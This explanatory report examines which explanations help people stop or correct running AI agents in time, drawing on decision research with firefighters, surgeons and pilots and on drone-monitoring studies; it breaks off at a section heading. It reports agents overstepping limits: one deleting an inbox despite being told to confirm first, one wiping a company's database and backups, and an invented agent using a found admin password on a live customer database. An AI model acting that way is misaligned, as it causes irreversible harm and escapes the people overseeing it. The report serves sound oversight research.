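# What Explanations Help a Human Overseer Intervene on an AI Agent in Real Time

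## What it takes to stop or correct a running agent in time

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human input between them. A coding agent, for example, reads a request, opens files, edits them, runs commands and continues until it finishes or something breaks. Other agents fly drones, steer ships or fill in web forms. The overseer is the person responsible for watching an agent and intervening when it goes wrong. Intervening means stopping, blocking, correcting or taking over from the agent while it is still working. Designers try to help overseers by giving them explanations, such as a highlighted warning sign, an account of how the agent got to this point, a forecast of its next move or a checklist of conditions. Some of these may help a person choose the right intervention sooner, but others may only give them more to read.

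Much oversight happens before or after the agent runs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use coding agents, found that they did little real-time monitoring. They set agents up in advance to avoid particular mistakes, revised plans with them, and reviewed the work afterwards. This approach works for code that nobody has run yet, but not for actions that cannot be undone. For such actions, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for checking during execution, because reviewing outputs misses some errors and no test before release can cover every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this real-time oversight, meaning that a person monitors continuously and halts, modifies or overrides single outputs before harm occurs.

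### Ways of intervening

An overseer can approve or refuse an action the agent proposes, pause the agent and let it resume, or stop it altogether. They can also correct the agent by changing an instruction or a limit, then let it continue, or they can take over the work themselves for a while. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, lets users take over in this way.

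*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2025) distinguishes continuous real-time control from case-by-case decisions, and how much time the overseer has depends on which applies. A self-parking car is under continuous control, so it keeps moving while the driver decides what to do. If she sees a group of preschoolers coming, she can hold the car until they have passed. If she sees that it will roll onto the soil around a tree, she can take the wheel or tell the car to turn sooner. An AI system that reorders goods for a warehouse makes case-by-case decisions, so an order can wait while a person considers it. Before anything ships, that person can change the quantity or delay the order until a storm is over.

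Herrmann also ranks interventions on six levels of mental effort. Pausing takes the least, since it requires one decision about when to resume. Taking over comes next, then changing data or rules, and changes whose side effects reach several processes at once take the most. The ranking comes from a psychological theory of planning, and Herrmann did not test it experimentally. Still, somebody with only seconds to act seems likely to manage only the lower levels.

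Coding agents can wait for approval at each step or run until someone interrupts them. New users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted about 5% of work steps and experienced users about 9%, according to Anthropic figures reported by the AI news site The Decoder. Anthropic thinks new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step individually, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, users are moving away from step-by-step approval as they gain experience.

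Whether a full stop counts as an intervention depends partly on the definition. Herrmann reserves the term for temporary changes, after which the system resumes, and treats the emergency stop separately. Gaube and colleagues include halting a process, which is the more useful definition for an agent about to do lasting damage. Herrmann makes a fair practical point, though, that people tend to avoid a full stop and let a doubtful process run because restarting can be awkward. Article 14 of the EU AI Act still requires that the overseer of a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. *The Law of Stop* (2026) objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order the halt, on what evidence, or what follows if the stop fails, comes too late or turns out to be wrong.

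### The time budget

"Too late" has a fairly exact meaning. The time budget is the time between the first available sign of trouble and the moment the harm can no longer be prevented. Within it the overseer has to do four things. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions that a machine can take over from a person into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action, and the same division works for the person who is left watching: notice, understand, choose, act. The intervention is in time if

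time to notice + time to understand + time to choose + time to act ≤ time budget

The time to act includes the time the command needs to take effect. It also depends on when information becomes available to the overseer. If a log reaches the overseer's screen ten seconds after the event, the overseer has lost ten seconds before they could have noticed anything. Gaube and colleagues make the same point about signs that are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems.

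An explanation can shorten the first three terms. It speeds up noticing only if it appears automatically where the overseer is already looking. Most explanations are designed to speed up understanding. An explanation also speeds up choosing if it makes the remedy obvious, although experienced people often recognise the situation and act with little deliberation (a recognition-primed decision).

An overseer who sees a problem may still be unable to stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting the inbox. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Yue could see what was happening but could not stop it from her phone, and had to run to her computer "like I was defusing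 a bomb". She needed a stop control within reach, and no explanation would have let her stop the agent sooner.

Explanations also take time to read. Adults read ordinary prose at roughly four words a second, so an 80-word account of the agent's reasoning takes about 20 seconds to read, plus time to think about it. An explanation helps only if it saves more time than it takes to read. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies review of research on people working with AI, doubts that long explanations ever meet this condition under heavy workload. It argues that people in fast-moving situations rely on displays of what the system is doing now, and that explanations of past reasoning mainly improve their understanding for next time.

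In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) measured how long people took to make decisions with different kinds of AI help. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. People who got a bare recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average. Those who got no recommendation but could explore the evidence and uncertainty themselves took 48.5 seconds, and the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Word puzzles are very different from overseeing a running agent, so the absolute times mean little here, but an extra 20 seconds would by itself use up the time available for many interventions.

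Another approach is to give the overseer more time to intervene. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, undo functions, and limits on autonomy that the deploying organisation can adjust. A confirmation prompt delays the harm until a person answers, and an undo function extends the time before an action becomes irreversible. Prompts slow the agent down, so the paper proposes tracing which of its planned actions depend on the held one and letting the others go ahead.

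Overseers cannot always stop or correct an agent in time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may fail against agents that work at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions. According to its founder, Jeremy Crane, the software company PocketOS lost its live database and its backups in April 2026 to a single command from a coding agent. Computing reported the incident under the headline *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and nobody can read much in that time. For operations too fast to follow, the National Academies committee expected people only to switch the automation off or change its behaviour after errors occur, not to intervene beforehand. So explanations matter most when an overseer without them would be slightly too late or only just in time.

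### Good stops and needless stops

An overseer can easily be fast by stopping every action immediately. A measure of intervention therefore has to count the good actions the overseer stops as well as the bad ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, does this. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people overseeing AI.

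Stopping a bad action is a hit. Stopping a good action is a false alarm. Letting a bad action through is a miss, and leaving a good one alone is a correct rejection. Let H be the share of bad actions that the overseer stops and F the share of good actions that the overseer stops. Two numbers then describe the overseer:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out the model behind the formulas, in which an observer gathers evidence and responds once it passes some threshold. Sensitivity, d', measures how well the overseer tells bad actions from good ones. It is the distance between the levels of evidence the two typically produce, in units of their spread. Response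 bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those levels. An overseer with a positive c is slow to intervene, while one with a negative c intervenes readily whatever the action.

Take two imaginary overseers, Ana and Ben.

| | Bad actions stopped (H) | Good actions stopped (F) | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84% | 16% | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
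| Ben | 93% | 30% | 1.48 | −0.52 | 2.00 | −0.48 |

Ana and Ben tell bad actions from good ones equally well (both have a d' of about 2.0), but Ben intervenes more readily. He therefore seems the better overseer if we look only at the bad actions. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 actions are bad. Ana stops about 8 of those, along with 158 good ones, while Ben stops about 9, along with 297 good ones. On average, Ben catches 0.9 more bad actions and needlessly stops 139 more good ones. This is worthwhile only if a missed bad action does more than about 154 times as much harm as a needless stop. The loss of a customer database is quite possibly that harmful, but a typing error in a draft is not.

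So there is no single right value of c. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with people checking AI-assisted work, gives the general rule:

best threshold = (good actions ÷ bad actions) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

The threshold here is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the evidence must be under a bad action than under a good one to make a stop worthwhile. Rare errors raise it and serious misses lower it. Over-reliance, accepting what the agent does when it is wrong, then amounts to setting the threshold too high for the stakes. The same paper also addresses a problem that can arise in any experiment with few failures. Someone who catches all of them has a hit rate H of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction is to add half a hit and divide by one more than the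 number of failures, so five out of five becomes 5.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.92.

An explanation can change c without changing d'. In the word-puzzle experiment, a bare recommendation lowered participants' c by 0.19 compared with no AI help, and a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty lowered it by 0.34. Neither significantly changed d'. A hit in that task meant spotting a theme that was really there, so the result does not show that explanations make people quicker to stop an agent. But it does suggest that counting only the failures people caught is not enough to determine whether an explanation helped them recognize failures or just made them more willing to intervene.

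### An invented example: twenty seconds before a deletion

Suppose a company tells its coding agent to delete old test records. The agent's login to the test database fails. The agent finds another password, which happens to open the live database, which holds customer records. The deletion command appears on the overseer's screen and will run in 20 seconds unless the overseer stops it.

In those 20 seconds, the overseer needs situation awareness, which the National Academies committee defines using Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, now the standard one. It has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of the situation, which here means seeing that the command is addressed to the live database. Level 2 is comprehending what they mean. The overseer understands that these are customers' records, so this is not the job the company asked for. Level 3 is projecting what comes next.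 The overseer foresees that in 20 seconds the records will start to disappear and customers will be locked out. People can reach one level and miss the next, so researchers who measure situation awareness ask operators about each level separately.

Four kinds of explanation could describe the same moment:

- Cue: Connected to: live database. Task: test database.
- Story: The test database refused the agent's login, so the agent searched the project files, found an administrator's password and used it, and that password opens the live database.
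- Projection: In 20 seconds the agent will delete 48,000 customer records, and the website will stop accepting logins.
- Requirement list: Test database only: not met. Records over a year old: met. Backup first: not met.

Each explanation leaves the overseer something different to work out. The cue takes under two seconds to read, but the overseer has to know at once why the mismatch is serious. The story takes about seven seconds. It explains the mistake and also shows that the agent had a password it should never have had, though the overseer could deal with that after stopping the deletion. The projection makes the stakes clear but doesn't show whether anyone intended the deletion. The requirement list shows two breaches, but it would have missed any condition that nobody thought to write down.

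Some made-up timings show how small the margin can be. Suppose the records will be lost in 20 seconds, and an unaided overseer needs 5 seconds to notice the command, 12 to understand it, 3 to choose a response and 2 to act. That takes 22 seconds, which is too late to save the records. If the cue takes 2 seconds to read and cuts understanding to 5, the total is 17 and the overseer acts in time. If the story takes 7 seconds to read and cuts understanding to 4, the total is 21, one second too late. A newcomer to whom "live database" means nothing in particular would spend 2 seconds reading the cue and still need 12 to understand the command, for a total of 24 seconds, 2 more than with no explanation.

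## How firefighters, surgeons and pilots decide under time pressure

A fire commander may have less than a minute to decide whether to pull a crew out of a building, and a surgeon has seconds to respond to sudden bleeding. Naturalistic decision making is the study of how people decide in settings like these. *Naturalistic decision making (NDM)* (Gore, Shortland and colleagues, 2023) describes such settings as complex, changing and uncertain, with serious consequences. *Macrocognition* (Klein and Wright, 2016) traces the field to the 1980s, when several researchers independently began studying decisions in workplaces instead of laboratories, and to a 1989 workshop of about 30 people.

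One of the main tools for studying these decisions is the critical decision method, an interview about a single real event. Gary Klein, a research psychologist, and his colleagues developed an early form of it for a US Army study of fire commanders. The interviewer asks the commander to describe a difficult incident from start to finish. The two then go back over the account to build a timeline of what happened and what the commander could see and knew at each point. Once the timeline is done, the interviewer asks about individual decisions, including what the commander was trying to achieve, whether he considered anything else, and what a less experienced officer might have done wrong. An interview generally took about two hours.

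Experts often can't say which cues they rely on. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. When researchers took them through specific cases, the nurses identified a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

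### The fireground study

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers with 12 to 37 years of experience about 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires. The researchers identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. The officers estimated that they made more than three quarters of these decisions in under a minute. In 61% of cases, the researchers judged that the officer was about to lose control of the situation or that somebody's life was at risk.

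In 127 of the 156 cases (81%), the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew what to do without considering alternatives. Commanders compared options side by side in 18 cases (just under 12%), and in the other 11 they faced something unfamiliar and had to invent a course of action. Many commanders insisted that they hadn't made decisions at all. The team had expected them to save time by comparing only two options, and had thought even this a radical hypothesis.

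The commanders also rarely thought of a particular earlier fire. The researchers specifically asked about this and found only three examples. In one, a commander noticed a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered one that had fallen off a roof, and moved the crowd back. The commanders had seen so many similar fires that their memories had merged into a general sense of what such a fire is like.

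In the best-known case in the study, a captain gave the right order without knowing why. He had taken his crew into a house where they could see flames in the next room. They sprayed the flames, but the fire kept coming back and the room stayed hot. It was also strangely quiet. The captain didn't understand what was happening, but he told his men to get out. He stayed a moment longer to look for a man he wrongly believed was missing, and jumped out of a window as the floor of the next room collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, which is why the water had little effect and the house was hot but quiet.

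The captain credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues attribute his decision to knowing how heat, noise and water normally go together in a house fire, and noticing that this fire didn't fit. That mismatch was enough for him to order the evacuation. He didn't need an explanation of the basement fire to do so, though one would have helped him put it out afterwards.

### The recognition-primed decision model

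Klein and his colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. For example, the commander at a plastics factory fire saw smoke coming from the front of the building (a cue) and took this for a simple fire. Recognising it gave him a goal, to get water onto the base of the fire, and a typical action, to aim the hoses at the source of the smoke. It also gave him an expectancy (a prediction he could check) that the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the fire.

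It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was deeper inside and sent a crew to the roof to let out the heat and smoke. They reported that one section felt spongy. He went up to check, agreed, and ordered everyone off because the fire was probably right below them. He never drew up a list of options. He acted on his first reading of the situation until something he expected didn't happen, and then formed a new reading.

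*Naturalistic Decision-Making in Sport* (Bossard, Kérivel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a simple match, where a person recognises the situation and takes the first adequate option, from an unfamiliar situation, which the person has to diagnose first. Diagnosis often involves constructing a story of how the situation developed. In one apartment fire, for example, the commander saw smoke from the eaves at the front and pictured how the fire must have climbed the laundry chute and spread along the top floor. He stopped trying to contain the fire and called for more crews to search for the residents.

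A commander who isn't sure about the typical action runs through it in his head before ordering it, which is called mental simulation. One commander had to rescue a barely conscious woman who was hanging face down from the supports of a highway sign while two of his crew held on to her. The standard harness fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it, saw that this would endanger her and the crew, and rejected it. He rejected a standard strap for the same reason. He tried to think of other ways to use the strap, but they were all too complicated to explain to the crew. Finally he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can be fastened from behind. He imagined each option in turn, without comparing any two, and took less than a minute in total.

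The belt wasn't a very good choice, because it was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat and the woman slipped out of it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that tying a rope to her wrists would have been simpler and safer. The model describes how people find an option that will probably work, which may not be the best one available.

If people choose by recognising, as the model holds, then an overseer of an AI agent will spend most of the available time understanding the situation and almost none choosing what to do. Klein and his colleagues came to see their own measurements as flawed because they had timed the choice of an action but not the sizing up of the situation, which was often the most important part. An overseer also has fewer actions to choose from than a fire commander, and often only has to decide whether to press pause, so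 help with weighing up options would save very little time.

### Surgeons

Surgeons seem to compare options more often than fire commanders do. *How do surgeons make intraoperative decisions?* proposed four strategies that surgeons might use during an operation: recognising the situation, following a rule, comparing options, and creating a new solution. It also noted that very few studies had examined the question directly.

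Pauley, Flin and colleagues (2011) interviewed 24 consultant surgeons for *Surgeons' intraoperative decision making and risk management*, using the critical decision method. Each surgeon recalled a case and picked out important decisions, and the researchers classified the key one. In 46% of cases the surgeon decided quickly and intuitively, and in 50% by comparing alternatives. At most one surgeon decided any other way, such as by following a rule.

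The surgeons' strategy was not related to how much time pressure they felt or to whether the operation was an emergency. This is some evidence against the idea that people switch to recognition because they are short of time. But the study included only 24 surgeons, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Anaesthetists' decisions look much more like those of fire commanders. *Understanding pre-hospital blood transfusion decision-making for injured patients* cites a study of anaesthetists who had trouble securing a patient's airway, in which 91% of decisions were recognition-primed. The first action they thought of was usually the one they took. This doesn't show that anaesthetists recognise twice as many situations as surgeons do, because Pauley and her colleagues counted one key decision per case, and people are probably more likely to remember a decision as key if they agonised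 over it. Klein's team, by contrast, counted about five decisions per incident, many of them routine.

It is hard to count how often people decide by following a rule. Klein's team had a category for such decisions and put nothing in it. To use the rule "If the roof is about to collapse, get out", a person has to recognise that the roof is about to collapse, and someone who recognises that doesn't need the rule. Doctors, however, do report using rules. In *Head, heart or checklist?*, a questionnaire survey at a London hospital, physicians reported making rule-based decisions significantly more than surgeons and anaesthetists did. The survey recorded doctors' own estimates of their habits, which nobody checked against particular decisions.

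In *When surgeons face intraoperative challenges*, Cristancho, Vanstone and colleagues observed surgery and then interviewed seven surgeons about unusual problems. A later analysis of 32 interviews, *Thinking like an expert*, describes a cycle in which surgeons assess a challenge and respond to it. That cycle fits the plastics factory better than a single flash of insight does. An overseer watching an agent for an hour would probably also form a view early and have to revise it.

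Whether an action can be undone also matters. According to *Decision Fatigue in the Attending Surgeon*, surgeons rely heavily on pattern recognition when a patient suddenly bleeds, but deliberate more carefully before an irreversible step such as dividing a critical structure. With an AI agent, it is usually the agent that is about to take the irreversible step, while the overseer's own action, a pause, is easy to undo. That is a good reason for the overseer to pause on a suspicion and work out the explanation afterwards.

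### Pilots

A pilot who has to divert can run into trouble by sticking to the first decision. Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 was flying from Crete to Hanover when its landing gear failed to retract fully, so it burned more fuel than usual. The captain could have landed at nearby Zagreb but tried to reach Vienna, probably because that suited the airline better. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed short of the runway.

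Fire commanders have the same weakness. Klein and colleagues noted that they tend to fight a fire for too long because their job is to put fires out. However, when a restaurant fire threatened a whole high-rise, one commander gave up the building and moved his crews back to the surrounding alleys, though a subordinate objected strongly and wanted to keep going. The commander believed that continuing would have exposed the entire block to the fire.

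In both cases the original plan was reasonable, but the situation then changed. People who continue with such a plan may have recognised the situation correctly at the start. Airlines therefore train crews to keep checking. Many European pilots learn a procedure called FOR-DEC (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check), in which the last step is to test whether the chosen plan still holds. An overseer who has approved an agent's plan similarly needs a way to check later whether it still holds.

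For *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed eight professional pilots, who averaged over 10,000 flying hours, about what help they would want with a diversion. They showed the pilots mock-ups of two decision aids, using a scenario in which a passenger has a heart attack. One aid ranked nearby airports by criteria the pilot had set. The other ran throughout the flight, not only in an emergency, and made no recommendation but flagged individual facts that needed attention, such as an unreliable helicopter service at one of the airports.

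The pilots said that under severe time pressure they mostly check whether the first available option is feasible and safe. They compare airports in detail only when they have more time. The fire commanders described a similar approach.

The pilots did not want to judge the aid's reliability in the middle of an emergency. Seven of the eight said they had to be able to rely on it, and one complained that checking it each time "occupies me more than making the decision myself". But six said they would double-check what it told them, and five said they would first reach their own decision. These statements are compatible if pilots can learn beforehand what the aid is good for. Half of the pilots wanted to get used to it during normal flights, and one estimated that he had experienced only four or five diversions in twelve years.

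Five of the eight pilots preferred the ranked list and two preferred the flags. Klein and his colleagues predicted in 1988 that people under time pressure would ignore or do worse with aids that offered options, and would do better with aids that helped them understand the situation. The pilots' preference seems to be weak evidence against this. They liked the list largely because its screen was less cluttered, four saw no big difference in what the two aids did, and five would have liked a combination. Nobody flew with either aid, so the study doesn't show which one leads to better or faster diversions.

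### How far to trust the interviews

Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own decisions afterwards. Of the 32 fireground incidents, 13 were more than a year old, and the captain's escape from the house had happened ten years earlier. People may remember a decision as more immediate than it was, especially if it turned out well. Officers also tended to pick challenging or unusual incidents, and there was no comparison group.

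The figure of 81% also depends on a broad definition of a decision point. The researchers counted any moment for which they could find at least two options, even if the officer had never thought of the second one. When officers couldn't name an alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested options themselves. The researchers counted every such moment as recognition. A stricter definition, limited to moments when the officer felt some doubt, would have produced a much lower percentage. The researchers also had no formal check on whether two people would classify the same decision the same way.

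The researchers also did not measure whether the decisions were right. They studied how commanders decided, and some of the incidents included errors of judgement. So the study gives no evidence that commanders who recognised the situation did better than those who compared options.

Still, some of these biases should have worked against the main finding. Difficult incidents ought to involve more deliberation than ordinary ones. The interviewers looked for deliberation first and asked about other ways of deciding only when they didn't find it, and the officers kept insisting that they hadn't weighed alternatives. I think the basic claim, that experienced people often act on the first workable option they recognise, is fairly safe, but the exact percentages aren't reliable. Klein and his colleagues presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

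Experiments on emergency decisions would help. *Identifying challenges to critical incident decision-making* (2023), a review of research on emergencies, says they used to seem ethically and practically difficult, but that realistic simulations now make them possible. Overseeing a software agent should be easier to simulate than fighting a house fire, since the overseer already works at a screen.

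### When to trust intuition

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had spent much of his showing how well experts use it. They expected to disagree on this question but mostly agreed. Both accepted the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition."

A person can have skilled intuition only under two conditions. First, the environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what is happening or about to happen. Second, the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building meets the first condition because there are very likely early signs that it will collapse. The stock market doesn't, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already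 reflect it.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions usually came true.

Experts can fail in an unfamiliar situation too. The fireground study included a fire at an oil pumping station, where a ruptured tank produced a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. The local fire chiefs had never seen anything like it, and one recalled that "our heads were like stone". They argued over what to do for two days and spent a third day planning. They brought the fire under control after a week, largely because they had called in consultants who knew this kind of fire. Eight of the study's 18 side-by-side comparisons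 came from this fire.

People who oversee AI agents probably meet the two conditions to different degrees for the agent and for the systems it works on. Databases, passwords and payment systems change slowly, and the signs of danger in them are valid whichever agent is at work. Deleting records from a live database, for example, will be as dangerous next year as it is today. An experienced database administrator already has good intuitions about such dangers, and a newcomer could learn the simplest cues quickly. Kahneman and Klein point out that chess masters need something like 10,000 hours of practice, but a child learns to tell dogs from cats from far fewer examples.

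The agent's own habits, however, can change whenever the developer replaces the underlying model. An overseer might learn over several months that a certain agent repeats a command two or three times just before it makes a bad mistake. The new agent may make its mistakes on the first attempt. The overseer's intuition would then be misleading, because a run without repeated commands would feel safe. When agents change every few months, few overseers will have time to learn their subtler habits, and those who do will have to keep relearning them.

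Overseers also get poor feedback. Someone can check afterwards whether a stopped command was harmful, but a bad change that the overseer lets through may go unnoticed for weeks. Serious failures may also be rare enough that an overseer can watch for months without seeing one. Pilots have this problem with diversions, and train for them in simulators. Overseers could likewise practise on recorded or staged failures, and repeat the exercise whenever the agent changes.

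Kahneman and Klein warn that people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill, so an overseer's confidence is weak evidence that the agent is doing fine. They also warn that professionals are often skilled at one part of their job and not at another, without noticing where the boundary lies. The database administrator may be excellent at spotting a dangerous command but no better than a beginner at judging whether an agent's stated reasons for it are true. People who supervise algorithms also tend to become passive and less vigilant, so even an expert may miss a cue that would have been obvious had they been doing the work themselves.

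### What the model predicts about explanations

If the model is right, experts should gain a lot from explanations that only show them the cues. They already know what the cues mean, and recognizing the situation will give them a goal and an action. They should gain even more from being told when an expectation has failed. In the plastics factory, the useful information was that the smoke had not turned white after 30 seconds. An agent's display could likewise state in advance what the agent expects and flag any difference from what happens. In the invented deletion example, it might read "Expected: about 300 test records. Selected: 48,000," which would be all an expert needed to know before pressing stop.

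A novice would get much less from the same display. When the crew in the plastics factory said the roof felt spongy, the commander went up to check, because all roofs can feel spongy to someone inexperienced. So telling a new firefighter to watch for spongy roofs is little help. Novices need to know what the cue means, and ideally how it differs from similar ones.

A little evidence of this difference comes from surgery. *Neuromonitoring Correlates of Expertise Level in Surgical Performers* describes an experiment in which medical students, trainee surgeons and senior surgeons watched videos of a gallbladder operation and considered what to do next. When the video didn't state the next step, the students showed more activity than the other two groups in a part of the brain associated with uncertainty. When it did, the difference disappeared. The review concludes that the videos probably contained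 enough cues for the surgeons but not for the students. Brain activity is an indirect measure, however, and being told the next step is not the same as learning what a cue means.

Novices can often follow an expert's reading of a situation even if they couldn't have produced it. Kahneman and Klein note that weaker chess players can see why a top player's move is good once someone has led them through it. Researchers turned the signs found in the study of neonatal nurses into a training programme for new nurses. Most of this teaching is best done before an emergency, but an explanation might have room for a few words of it.

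In the invented deletion, the newcomer took 24 seconds to respond to the bare cue, and the records were gone after 20. If the display adds "real customers' records, cannot be restored", the newcomer spends 2 more seconds reading but needs only 5 seconds to understand the situation instead of 12, so the total falls to 19 seconds. The expert understands no faster with the added words, and the extra reading raises the expert's total from 17 seconds to 19. The best explanation therefore differs between overseers, and experiments that compare novices with experts, such as one with players of the video game Minecraft, test the model better than averages over everyone.

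Designers also have to find out which cues matter. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, complained that designers usually learn what task a system is for, but not which difficult decisions its operators will face or how they will make them. He recommended interviewing experienced operators first. A new AI agent may not have any experienced operators, so designers will have to start with people who know the systems the agent can damage.

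## Explanations that point to cues

A cue-based explanation points to the few signs that matter and leaves the overseer to interpret them. A designer has to decide which signals to monitor, which to show at a given moment, and how to draw the overseer's attention to them. Much of the evidence comes from people monitoring drones, whose control screens can show more readings than anyone can follow.

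### Choosing a few signs out of many

*Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated control screen for four delivery drones. The screen shows 32 readings, eight for each drone, such as battery level, wind speed and whether the rotors work. A simple rule that highlights every dangerous reading for five seconds could draw the user's attention to a danger they already know about and away from another.

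The researchers therefore had the software keep an estimate of what the user believes about each reading. The estimate is correct when the user looks at a reading and becomes outdated as the reading changes. The software then learns, by trial and error with a simulated user, to keep this cost low:

cost = sum over all readings of (importance × gap between true value and user's belief) + 500 × number of highlights

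Rotor status, which is 0 or 1, has an importance of 100, while distance to the destination has an importance of 1. A rotor failure that the user doesn't know about therefore adds a penalty of 100 at every time step. Showing a highlight for one step adds a penalty of 500, so it is worthwhile only if it makes the user aware of the failure more than about five steps sooner.

In one simulated episode, a drone met dangerous winds just as a failed rotor began working again. The software highlighted only the rotor. The simulated user looked at the wind reading and then at the rotor, and the software removed the highlight. At other times the software failed to highlight serious problems. The researchers had not yet tested the software with real people, who may look at a reading without taking it in.

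*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested a simpler rule with real people. In the study, 25 students, most of them in military training, protected a simulated convoy using three drones while an eye tracker followed where they looked. If a student didn't look at an important event, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the screen showed a message, a colour change or a blinking box. Each student did one mission with these cues and one without.

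Overall, the students scored higher with the cues, but the improvement appeared only among those who did the mission without cues first. The researchers suggest that people use cues better once they know the task. But practice could produce the same pattern. If practice and cues each raise scores by a similar amount, students who get the cues second benefit from both, while for the others the two effects cancel out. So the experiment doesn't show whether cues help beginners. The cues also didn't significantly shorten the time students took to make their first decision after an interruption.

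Showing fewer cues often works better. Jei and colleagues describe an experiment by Frame and colleagues (2022) on reading military scenes. One aid marked every person and vehicle, and the other marked only the most relevant items, including less obvious ones such as weapons and gas canisters. People identified the important elements better with the second aid, which marked fewer things. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, reports that drivers notice highlighted hazards sooner and brake more smoothly, but that highlighting every visible pedestrian can be harmful. A box around a pedestrian may hide the posture and small movements that show what the person is about to do.

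Leaving out detail may also help people follow several events at once. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), six out of seven drone experts who got minimal explanations noticed both actions the drones had taken on their own, though they didn't know the operational details. The study recommends showing remote pilots only what they need for an immediate decision.

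### Three places where a cue can fail

Gaube and colleagues set out three conditions for successful monitoring. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. Useful cues in their framework include outputs that differ from the usual pattern, violations of the field's rules, and disagreements with a reliable outside source.

Availability was the main problem in an experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people do short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. In one, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a bill. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects of this kind.

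In 34 of the 43 failures, participants produced no evidence that could have revealed the defect. They relied on the checks, reran the example they had been given, or tested for a different problem. In five failures they had the evidence but misread it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. In 79% of the failed tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

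A cue could have helped with many of those 34 failures. For the refund defect, the line "Charged 50, refunded 50, balance 50" would be enough. But a person or program would first have to devise and run that test. When the automatic checks failed, with a comment naming the problem, participants readily saw that the code was faulty. They had several minutes to review finished code, so an overseer with 20 seconds would depend even more on evidence prepared by someone else.

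Highlighting most directly improves detection. Wu and Feit (2024), in *Enhancing Saliency Prediction in Monitoring Tasks*, tracked the eyes of 28 people monitoring four simulated drones. When a problem arose, the relevant icon turned yellow half of the time. People looked at a highlighted icon sooner, after about one second on average, and by four seconds some of their attention had moved elsewhere. They didn't look at it for longer or return to it more often than without the highlight. This suggests that highlighting gets people to look at the sign sooner but doesn't make them study it more closely.

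Overseers still have to interpret the cue. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

### The drone takeover experiment

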